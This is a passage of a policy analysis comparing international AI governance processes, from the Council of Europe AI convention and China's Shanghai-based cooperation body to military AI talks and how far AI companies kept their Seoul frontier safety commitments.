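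Closed drafting could still have made it easier for a government to hold out. A government that has to explain in public why human rights rules should not cover its companies may find the argument uncomfortable, and the reported American motive suggests that Washington expected this. But by June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* had reported the American position, along with talks about a wider exception for national security. More than 90 organisations and academics later signed an open letter, supported by CAIDP, that opposed blanket exemptions for defence and national security and called for equal treatment of companies and governments. They won neither demand, though the duty to address companies' risks is stronger than leaving companies out altogether.

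The Council's own parliamentarians had no more success. They debated the text in April 2024, a month after the negotiators had finished it, and CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that they regretted its unequal treatment of governments and companies.

The smaller losses are harder to explain. The published drafts do not show which government objected to the article on health and the environment, or whether anyone received something in exchange. An open drafting group might have kept the article, since no government is known to have threatened to walk out over it. If closed drafting did weaken the treaty, it probably did so in clauses like this one.

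### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence: 20 countries and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Wahl writes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. It is therefore not in force, contrary to some websites. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the Council's members still have to ratify.

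All five states that had threatened to stay out have signed the treaty. The United States, the UK and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris AI summit. Other governments accepted a weaker clause on companies partly to get these signatures. None of the five has ratified the treaty, so they are not yet bound to carry it out. The United States looks unlikely to ratify while its administration rejects global governance of AI.

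Three signatories have declared how they will deal with companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, which it had already passed, so its ratification will probably change little for companies in Europe. Ratification does make it harder for the EU to weaken the Act without explaining how it still meets its treaty obligations.

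The number of signatures looks low partly because few countries can sign. Countries outside the Council of Europe that did not negotiate the text can join only by invitation, after the treaty enters into force and with the consent of every party, according to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024). Of the 57 states that took part in the drafting, 20 have signed and another 27 belong to the EU. Four of the remaining ten are Council of Europe members: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

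### An organisation founded the day before the conference

When the drafting began in 2022, Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, warned that states which do not respect democracy or human rights might otherwise set the world's standards for AI. China proposed its own organisation on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced the idea at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual trade fair and policy meeting (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025).

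Governments signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster, confirms this timing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) still calls the signing a major outcome of the conference.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The organisation is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote cooperation and global governance, and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The announcement does not mention specific duties for members, how they will vote, who will pay, or how many must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Agreements that found organisations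 usually oblige members to take part and contribute money more than to change their laws, but the announcement does not show whether this one does the same.

The ministry does not name the governments that negotiated the text either. China may have written it and invited others to sign, or several countries may have bargained over it for months. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any country won a concession. In Strasbourg, the published drafts at least let them infer this. The signatories are not necessarily hiding the agreement, since UN members must register their treaties with the UN once these are in force, and the UN publishes them.

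The main announcements give incomplete lists of signatories. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and adds ten African and twelve Asian countries. That makes 28, so the 29th may be China, if the Asian total excludes it. The foreign ministry also names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia.

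Shanghai's government places all the signatories in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, which rules out the United States, Canada and Australia. By AsiaOne's count, at most one is from western Europe. Neither announcement says why other countries did not join or whether China invited them. None of the eleven countries named in these accounts, including China, has signed the Framework Convention. One of them, Serbia, belongs to the Council of Europe and could have signed both.

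Ministers signed the agreement before the open conference began, so those attending could not change its wording, though China may have consulted some of them earlier. The conference drew more than 400,000 visitors and 1,568 experts, including 11 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

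The conference could still have helped in other ways. Li presented the proposal there in 2025, and the next year's conference gave negotiators an obvious deadline. It also gave ministers a reason to be in Shanghai, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. A foreign ministry could have held a ceremony without a trade fair, but it would probably have drawn less attention.

The conference produced two texts of its own, an action plan on AI cooperation and development and another on ethical governance. The Shanghai government lists them as outcome documents, separately from the founding agreement. They are a better guide than that agreement to what the conference itself achieved, although the list does not show whether the visitors helped write them.

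### Two treaties and a summit declaration

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 is a useful comparison because it had the largest number of endorsements of any AI summit text.

| | Framework Convention | World AI Cooperation Organization | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | General principles; each state chooses its measures | General aims announced; members' duties not announced | General and voluntary |
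| Legal force | Binding on parties once in force; not yet in force | A treaty; conditions for taking effect not announced | None |
| Time taken | 26 months from zero draft to signature | Just under 12 months from proposal to signature | Just over 12 months between the Paris and New Delhi texts |
| Support | 20 countries and the EU signed; the EU ratified | 29 countries signed | 89 countries and two organisations endorsed |

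These times are only roughly comparable, because the Framework Convention's runs from a complete draft and the Shanghai agreement's from a speech. Counting the earlier expert committee would add almost three years to the Strasbourg total. The Shanghai agreement may have been quicker because governments kept the talks private, but founding an organisation is also easier than agreeing on rules for every public authority that uses AI, particularly if governments that dislike the idea do not sign.

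The convention is legally binding, but many of its articles are vague. They require a state to "adopt or maintain measures" towards some goal, and a government can often cite laws it already has. The Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks was more specific, although it had no legal force. However, the convention sets up a regular conference of the parties, where governments can ask one another what they have done, and the Seoul ministers had no such body.

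The more binding texts also have fewer supporters, as expected if governments are careful about what they sign. But the organisers' choices explain some of the difference. The Council of Europe limited who could join, and China proposed an organisation that it would host itself, whereas India wanted as many names as possible on a text that governments could endorse without giving anything up. The New Delhi Declaration, which requires the least of its supporters, is the only one of the three backed by both the United States and China.

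## Military AI as one problem in several venues

The New Delhi Declaration and the Council of Europe's treaty differ in subject as well as format, so comparing them shows little about the effect of openness. Military AI allows a closer comparison because governments discussed it in three settings between 2023 and 2026. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) were open forums. The United States and its allies wrote a Political Declaration on military AI and asked other governments to endorse it. The expert group on autonomous weapons kept meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where one objection can block a text but observers can follow much of the work.

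### Who took part and what they supported

The first REAIM summit resulted from a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament called on its government to work on a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons, according to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). About 2,000 people came to The Hague in February 2023, including officials, academics, campaigners and companies with products to show (Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023)). The summit did not produce a treaty. In its *Call to Action*, REAIM (2023) invited states to write national strategies on military AI and asked companies to share good practice.

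*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that 57 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the Call to Action. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not, and the organisers had not invited Russia. The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a more detailed *Blueprint for Action*, which 61 states supported, according to South Korea's Foreign Ministry. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that China was among the nearly 100 countries at the summit but did not sign.

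The figures for the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, vary because governments kept joining. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, based on a Reuters report, gives 35 of the 85 governments attending. Three weeks later RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore research institute, put the number at 40. The Spanish foreign ministry's list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has no date but names 45 states, so it is presumably the latest of the three. Even 45 is the lowest total of any REAIM summit, and neither the United States nor China is on the list. (The Reuters report also implies that China stayed out of the 2023 text, which it signed.)

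RSIS suggests that the series lost momentum when the third summit was delayed from late 2025 to 2026, and that US relations with China and Europe had worsened. But about two weeks after the A Coruña summit, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at another open forum. Their refusal in A Coruña therefore probably had more to do with the subject or the text than with the open format.

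The State Department presented the Political Declaration at the Hague summit, but it was the work of officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and allied governments, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). Steene, a Pentagon adviser, was one of those officials. The final version, from November 2023, lists ten measures, such as testing systems throughout their working lives and being able to switch them off. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November, and 54 had done so by the following March, when the State Department hosted the first meeting of endorsers (Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024)). The list of endorsers that the U.S. State Department (2023) published in November 2023 did not include China, India, Israel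 or Russia.

| | REAIM summits | Political Declaration | CCW expert talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Open forum | Officials wrote the text; endorsing states hold the follow-up meetings | Mixed: observers and published drafts, but some closed sessions |
| Participants | Governments, companies, researchers, campaigners | Endorsing states | 128 parties, plus observers |
| Agenda | All military uses of AI | All military uses of AI | Autonomous weapons |
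| Text | Call to Action, Blueprint for Action, Pathways to Action | Ten measures | Elements of a possible instrument |
| Support | 57, 61 and 45 states | 54 states by March 2024 | Consensus |
| Notable refusals | India and Israel (2023), China (2024), US and China (2026) | China, India, Israel, Russia | None on the elements; US and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty |
| Time taken | Three texts in three years | Under nine months from first version to first endorsements | Three years for the elements, ten since states created the group |

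### What the weapons talks agreed and what they postponed

When the first REAIM summit met, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. By December 2025 its chair had a draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with a working definition, several prohibitions and a list of precautions. *Rolling text* is far more specific about weapons than any REAIM text. Many of its prohibitions restate the existing law of war, for example by ruling out weapons that are inherently indiscriminate. More is added by the precautions, under which states should restrict the types of target a weapon may attack, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it can make on its own.

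The draft included a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", and some delegations took advantage of this. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. A week later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

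The review conference in November had to decide whether to start those negotiations. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 negotiating days in each of the next two years, with a "draft protocol" by 2028. He and the conference's president then discussed the mandate with diplomats behind closed doors (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the end. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to the consensus rule and to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which thinks existing law is enough.

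The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. The result is a small step forward, because the new mandate is for an instrument rather than elements of one. But the states that oppose a treaty can still refuse in 2028 anything they conceded this time.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The wording on human control shows how these venues affect one another more clearly than the number of signatures does. The sentence on nuclear weapons comes from a pledge the United States, Britain and France made in a 2022 paper for a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons.

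The United States put the same sentence into the first version of its Political Declaration in February 2023. The Hague Call to Action, which governments agreed to on the same day, does not mention nuclear weapons. By November the sentence was gone from the Political Declaration too. Steene and Jenks go through the final text paragraph by paragraph but do not discuss the omission. The United States may have cut the sentence to attract more endorsements. No state had publicly endorsed the first version by the time the law journal's article appeared, while 32 endorsed the final one almost immediately. But the United States had also spent those months revising other parts of the text and lobbying for it, so the cut may have had little effect on endorsements.

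The Blueprint for Action, adopted at an open forum in Seoul (REAIM, 2024), later repeated the sentence almost word for word and added that it does not prejudice "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". States without nuclear weapons would have had good reason to want that addition. The forum increased the number of states supporting the sentence from three to 61.

Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi made their narrower statement in Lima, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had attended the Seoul summit without signing, so in private talks it accepted a weaker form of a commitment it had declined to endorse publicly. Washington was already urging China to make such a pledge before the Seoul summit, so the summit may not have led to the Lima statement.

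The text from the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, does not mention human control over nuclear decisions, although an expert commission created by the first summit recommended a legally binding agreement on it. RSIS finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. It points out that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risks. That explains why there was no binding agreement, but not why the voluntary sentence from Seoul was also dropped. Britain and France helped write the original sentence, and both endorsed the A Coruña text without it.

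### Human judgement and control over the use of force

The argument about conventional weapons involves two older phrases. A 2012 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". From 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 promoted "meaningful human control", which the Red Cross and many governments took up. A commander who studies the situation and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised judgment. Control suggests that someone can also limit or stop the weapon after launch. Countries that want few restrictions therefore tend to prefer "judgment".

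| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | REAIM, The Hague | "human oversight" |
| Nov 2023 | Political Declaration | "appropriate context-informed judgments" |
| July 2024 | CCW draft | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" |
| Sept 2024 | REAIM, Seoul | "human judgement and control over the use of force" |
| Nov 2024 | CCW draft | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" |
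| Dec 2025 | CCW draft | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Feb 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | AI should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" |
| Sept 2026 | CCW final report | "control and human judgment", as delegates quoted it |

The July 2024 CCW wording comes from Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), and the November wording comes from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

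The REAIM wording became stronger in Seoul and weaker in A Coruña. The Seoul text covers the use of force in general, although it asks only for "appropriate measures that relate to" judgement and control. (Spain's foreign ministry later attributed the phrase "meaningful human control" to the Seoul text, which does not contain it.) The sentence on judgement in REAIM (2026), adopted in A Coruña, applies only to "decision support systems", software that advises people, so it does not cover a drone that picks its own targets. The same paragraph also asks for an appropriate degree of human involvement, depending among other things on "risks and benefits", which gives governments wide discretion over how much involvement to require.

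The CCW wording grew stronger during 2024 and then weaker at the end. The final version says "control and human judgment", so the word "human" no longer clearly applies to control. A government could argue that software which keeps a weapon inside a set area provides the control. Delegations had argued about this phrase for years, so they were unlikely to have reordered it by accident. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, also reports that phrases on human control and protection were missing from the result.

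Hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Governments can thus accept almost any of these phrases if they are free to define them, and the list of precautions in the CCW text may matter more than the phrase it supports.

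### Did the open summits supply the language?

REAIM describes itself as a platform "to incubate and nurture ideas" for other initiatives. The best evidence that it did this for the CCW is from 2024. The CCW draft used "involvement and judgement" in July, REAIM's Seoul summit endorsed "judgement and control" in September, and by November the CCW draft also included "control".

But the CCW group had met for a week at the end of August, ten days before the Seoul summit opened. Many delegations had wanted the word "control" for a decade, and the group's own session is the simplest explanation for the change. A Dutch ambassador chaired the expert group and the Netherlands co-hosted the summit, so Dutch officials could have carried wording between the two processes in either direction. States could also have made the same demand in both places.

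Another phrase clearly appeared first in the formal CCW talks. The guiding principles that CCW states endorsed in 2019 include the idea that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Five years later, the open forum repeated this in its Seoul text, which states that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines".

The language on bias is a better example of wording that entered the CCW from outside. The December 2025 draft asks states to mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", as well as *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The Political Declaration covers both. Steene and Jenks trace the Declaration's passage on unintended bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and note that it closely resembles a passage NATO adopted that also mentions data sets. Defence officials wrote these texts, and the United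 States and its allies could have taken the language to the CCW themselves.

Outsiders influenced the vocabulary, but mainly through the formal talks. Article 36 and the Red Cross pressed for "meaningful human control" as observers at the CCW. None of the texts in the table uses the full phrase, and ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) shows that the Red Cross was still asking for it during the review conference. But the CCW text does include "control", despite the American preference for "judgement" alone.

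REAIM had a clearer effect on where governments meet. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The second called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which RSIS expected in June 2026. The resolutions broadened the UN's discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons, but they did not commit any state to a rule.

Some campaigners feared that the voluntary texts would hurt efforts to reach a treaty. When the Political Declaration appeared, an official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called it "an attempt to radically undermine" that work. Support for a treaty does not seem to have suffered. In November 2026, the same campaign counted 98 states that backed or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But the voluntary texts may have made it easier for the United States to refuse a treaty, because it could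 point to them as an alternative.

### What the comparison holds constant

REAIM and the Political Declaration are the closest match. Both cover all military uses of AI, and both are non-binding and voluntary. The main difference is that REAIM admitted outsiders. The two attracted similar numbers of states, at least until 2024, and South Korean officials acknowledged that REAIM's Seoul text covered much of the same ground as the American one (Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*). The Political Declaration, which officials wrote among themselves, is slightly firmer, since its endorsers state that they "will" implement its measures, while endorsers of REAIM's Call to Action mostly recognise problems and issue invitations. China signed the Call to Action in 2023 but not the Political Declaration, which it might have refused simply because it was American,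 however it was drafted.

A second pair suggests that the decision rule matters a lot. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold. Three weeks later, CCW states could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Many of the same governments took part in both, but opponents could block the CCW decision, whereas in the General Assembly they could only vote against the resolution. The rule is probably not the whole explanation, because voting for a resolution commits a government to less than agreeing to a negotiating mandate does. Still, if the Seoul summit had required consensus, China alone could have stopped the Blueprint, regardless of how many campaigners attended.

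Signatures are also a poor guide to what governments want. Austria and Türkiye both endorsed the A Coruña text and joined the CCW consensus in September. Austria wants a treaty as soon as possible, while Türkiye insists that the group's work must not become the basis for one. Both could accept the same language because it left the question of a treaty open.

The comparison cannot remove several differences between the venues. Russia belongs to the CCW but was not invited to The Hague. The CCW covers only conventional weapons, so it could never have adopted the nuclear sentence. Text negotiated there might also become law, which gives governments a reason to fight over single words that they would let pass at a summit. Governments used the voluntary venues for the parts of military AI that were easiest to agree on, so the selection problem persists within a single subject. The United States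 also changed its position while the REAIM format stayed the same, endorsing the 2023 and 2024 texts under President Biden and refusing the 2026 text under President Trump.

A clearer test may come if the CCW group fails again in 2028 and supporters of a treaty take the issue elsewhere. They could start from the text the CCW agreed on, with many of the same delegates and observers but without the veto. If they produced a treaty quickly, it would be hard to attribute the speed to openness, because the talks would be about as open as before.

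## Whether promises made at forums were kept and became law

Most texts on military AI are too vague for an outsider to tell whether a government has kept its word. The promise AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 is much easier to check, because each company agreed to publish a specific kind of document by a set date. Several groups have since looked for those documents, and lawmakers in Europe and California have made similar ones compulsory. Seoul is therefore the best case for the view that open forums have effects, though some of what followed would probably have happened without it.

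### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a database copy of the text, lists nine American firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI (France), Cohere (Canada), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China), now called Z.ai.

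Each company undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, the company would:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, in a form that lets people assess whether a model has crossed them;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- say what it would do if a model reached one, including, "in the extreme", not developing or deploying the model at all;
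- explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, if they do.

The text allowed companies to withhold sensitive commercial information and to change their approach as the science developed, as long as they published their reasons for the change.

The text lists eight "current best practices", such as outside testing and protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). These cover the same subjects, in the same order, as eight commitments that the White House had obtained from companies in 2023. The open forum added the framework and the date to those earlier commitments.

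Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at first, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese firms. Three days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, bringing the number of signatories to 20. By then, 17 Chinese developers had made a separate pledge in China. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), they promised risk management throughout development and "realistic safety risk baselines", which resembles the Seoul text.

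### How many published a framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A month after the Paris deadline, the list had twelve, counting a draft from xAI. In December 2025 it still had the same twelve companies. Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on devices.

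Ten of the 16 original signatories had therefore published a framework that METR counted. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that also graded the contents of the frameworks, announced in February 2025 that ten of the 16 had not fulfilled every part of the promise (The Midas Project (2025)). The two counts are compatible because METR records only whether a framework exists. If the six companies without a framework are among the Midas Project's ten failures, the other four published frameworks that fell short. The Midas Project names Meta and xAI among the companies that failed.

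Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, have also assessed the frameworks, as has the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies twice a year.

| Tracker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Each part of the Seoul promise, 16 companies | Best grade B−; six companies got an F |
| METR, December 2025 | Whether a framework exists, 20 companies | 12 published |
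| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | 65 criteria based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, 12 frameworks | 8% to 34%, median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute, June 2026 | Expert panel's grades for frameworks, nine companies | B− to F |

Anthropic ranked first with all three trackers that gave grades, but it got a B− from two and 34% from the third. The results differ mostly because the trackers used different criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for measures the companies had never promised in Seoul, such as internal audits and an executive in charge of risk. They concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculate that a company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low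 median.

A fairer test is to compare the frameworks with the terms of the promise. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 do all three. By this count, six of the 20 signatories have published the core of what they promised.

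Even those six left themselves room not to comply. Google said in its February 2025 framework that following it might depend on whether other companies adopted similar protocols, and Meta limited some security measures in its own framework to what was "commercially practicable". Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development, and often did not specify who would decide.

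### Promises that became weaker

The latest check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Of the Seoul signatories in the index, only Zhipu and Mistral had still not published a framework, 16 months after the deadline. The index lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented theirs, based in Anthropic's case on its own survey response. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs.

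The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text because it has no exception for competitors. The text does let companies change how they meet the commitments, and they could cite this in their defense, but not halting when risks are intolerable is closer to giving up a commitment.

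Anthropic's policy shows how often these documents change. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 1.0 from September 2023, version 3.0 from February 2026 and four more versions since. The institute's reviewers want Anthropic to reverse what they call a "walk-back" on pausing in version 3.0.

The reviewers are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risks. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add safety controls themselves. This is a reasonable objection to some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral did not publish the framework it had promised.

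### What the summit itself caused

Three of the original signatories already had detailed policies when they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind four days before the summit. The Seoul text drew on this existing practice. Because these three policies came first, the summit can have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks.

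The dates suggest that it contributed to most of the nine. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve frameworks, over half of them announced in 2025. METR's list already included all twelve in March, so at least seven must have appeared in the first quarter, around the Paris deadline. No other signatory published one in the rest of the year. If companies had gradually adopted the idea from one another, the dates should be more spread out.

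The EU may also have prompted companies to write these frameworks. Its draft code for AI developers had included a duty to write one since November 2024, so companies that sell in Europe expected to need one. But the EU's rules did not apply until August 2025, so they don't explain the rush in February. The summit most likely led some companies to publish earlier, and led others, particularly those with few legal reasons to publish, to do so at all. G42 in Abu Dhabi may be in the second group.

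Comparing signatories with non-signatories would help, but there are very few companies to compare. In the Future of Life Institute's index, five of the seven signatories have a framework, and the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, don't. But both are Chinese, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one either. Nationality therefore predicts whether a company has a framework better than signing does.

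*The Future of the AI Summit Series* claims that the summits also had a less visible effect, strengthening the safety teams inside companies. An employee who wants a safety framework can make more progress when the chief executive has accepted a deadline for it in front of two governments. But nobody has published evidence of this effect from inside the companies.

### Promises to the White House

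The White House commitments are a useful comparison because companies made them to one government, without a summit. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

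| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| Signed in July 2023 (7) | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 (8) | 45% |
| Apple, signed in July 2024 | 13% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum (6) | 74% |
| Other companies (10) | 41% |

OpenAI had the highest score, 83%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include most of the leading American developers, publishes advice on meeting such commitments. That advice may have helped its members score higher, but the commitments were also written for them. Palantir and Salesforce, by contrast, mostly build products on other firms' models.

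Scores varied even more between commitments. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with 92%, partly because those that make no such content got full marks. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits their other figures. Eleven companies scored zero, three scored two thirds, and the other two could have scored at most a third.

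A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures private, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything, so the true rate of compliance could be well above 53%. But companies also got credit for things they would have done anyway. For example, all 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them. The study can't show how much the White House changed what companies did, and it recommends that companies in future report what they did differently because of a commitment.

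Seoul's ten of 16 and the White House's 53% can't be compared directly, because the first figure counts documents and the second counts practices. It is more useful to compare the commitments within the White House text. The researchers struggled most with phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams", and only two companies met their test for that one. The Seoul promise was easier to check because there was no dispute about whether a framework existed on 10 February 2025.

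### Reports under the Hiroshima process

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process asks companies to supply the missing evidence. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers in 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme to go with it. A company answers a questionnaire covering seven areas, such as risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

About 20 organisations, many of them Japanese, took part in the first round of reporting. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, had not. Neither had the three Chinese companies, but China does not belong to the G7, which created the scheme.

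This government initiative received much less publicity than a summit, and the companies that took part were the same three that already had frameworks before Seoul. A standard questionnaire makes answers easier to compare than twelve documents with different headings. But nobody verifies the answers, and a company that stays out faces no obvious penalty. So far, the scheme has done more to collect information from willing companies than to change how the others behave.

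### Into European law

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was the Seoul promise's clearest route into law. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, including extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act required the code's drafters to take international approaches into account, which gave them official grounds to consider texts from forums.

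The drafting was fairly open. Independent experts led it, and according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an initial consultation drew 427 submissions and a survey on the first draft drew another 354. Unlike visitors to an AI summit, respondents could read a draft and object to specific wording before the text was final.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* shows that the first draft of the code closely followed the Seoul text. Both require a framework that says how the company assesses risks, which risks it will not accept and how it reduces them. The final code also requires each company to define measurable risk levels. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve published frameworks did badly on this point.

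Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. MLex (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the Commission had formally recognised the code as a way to comply. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 initial signatories. Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must therefore show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

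Mistral also signed the code. If its models pose systemic risk under the Act, the company must give the EU's AI Office the kind of framework it never published after Seoul, though the public might still not see it.

The Seoul summit deserves only part of the credit for the code's requirement that companies write frameworks. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies signed in Seoul, so a code was coming in any case. The summit could influence what the code contained, but the drafters could also have copied the idea of frameworks directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, requiring frameworks from everyone was probably easier once 16 companies on three continents had agreed to write them.

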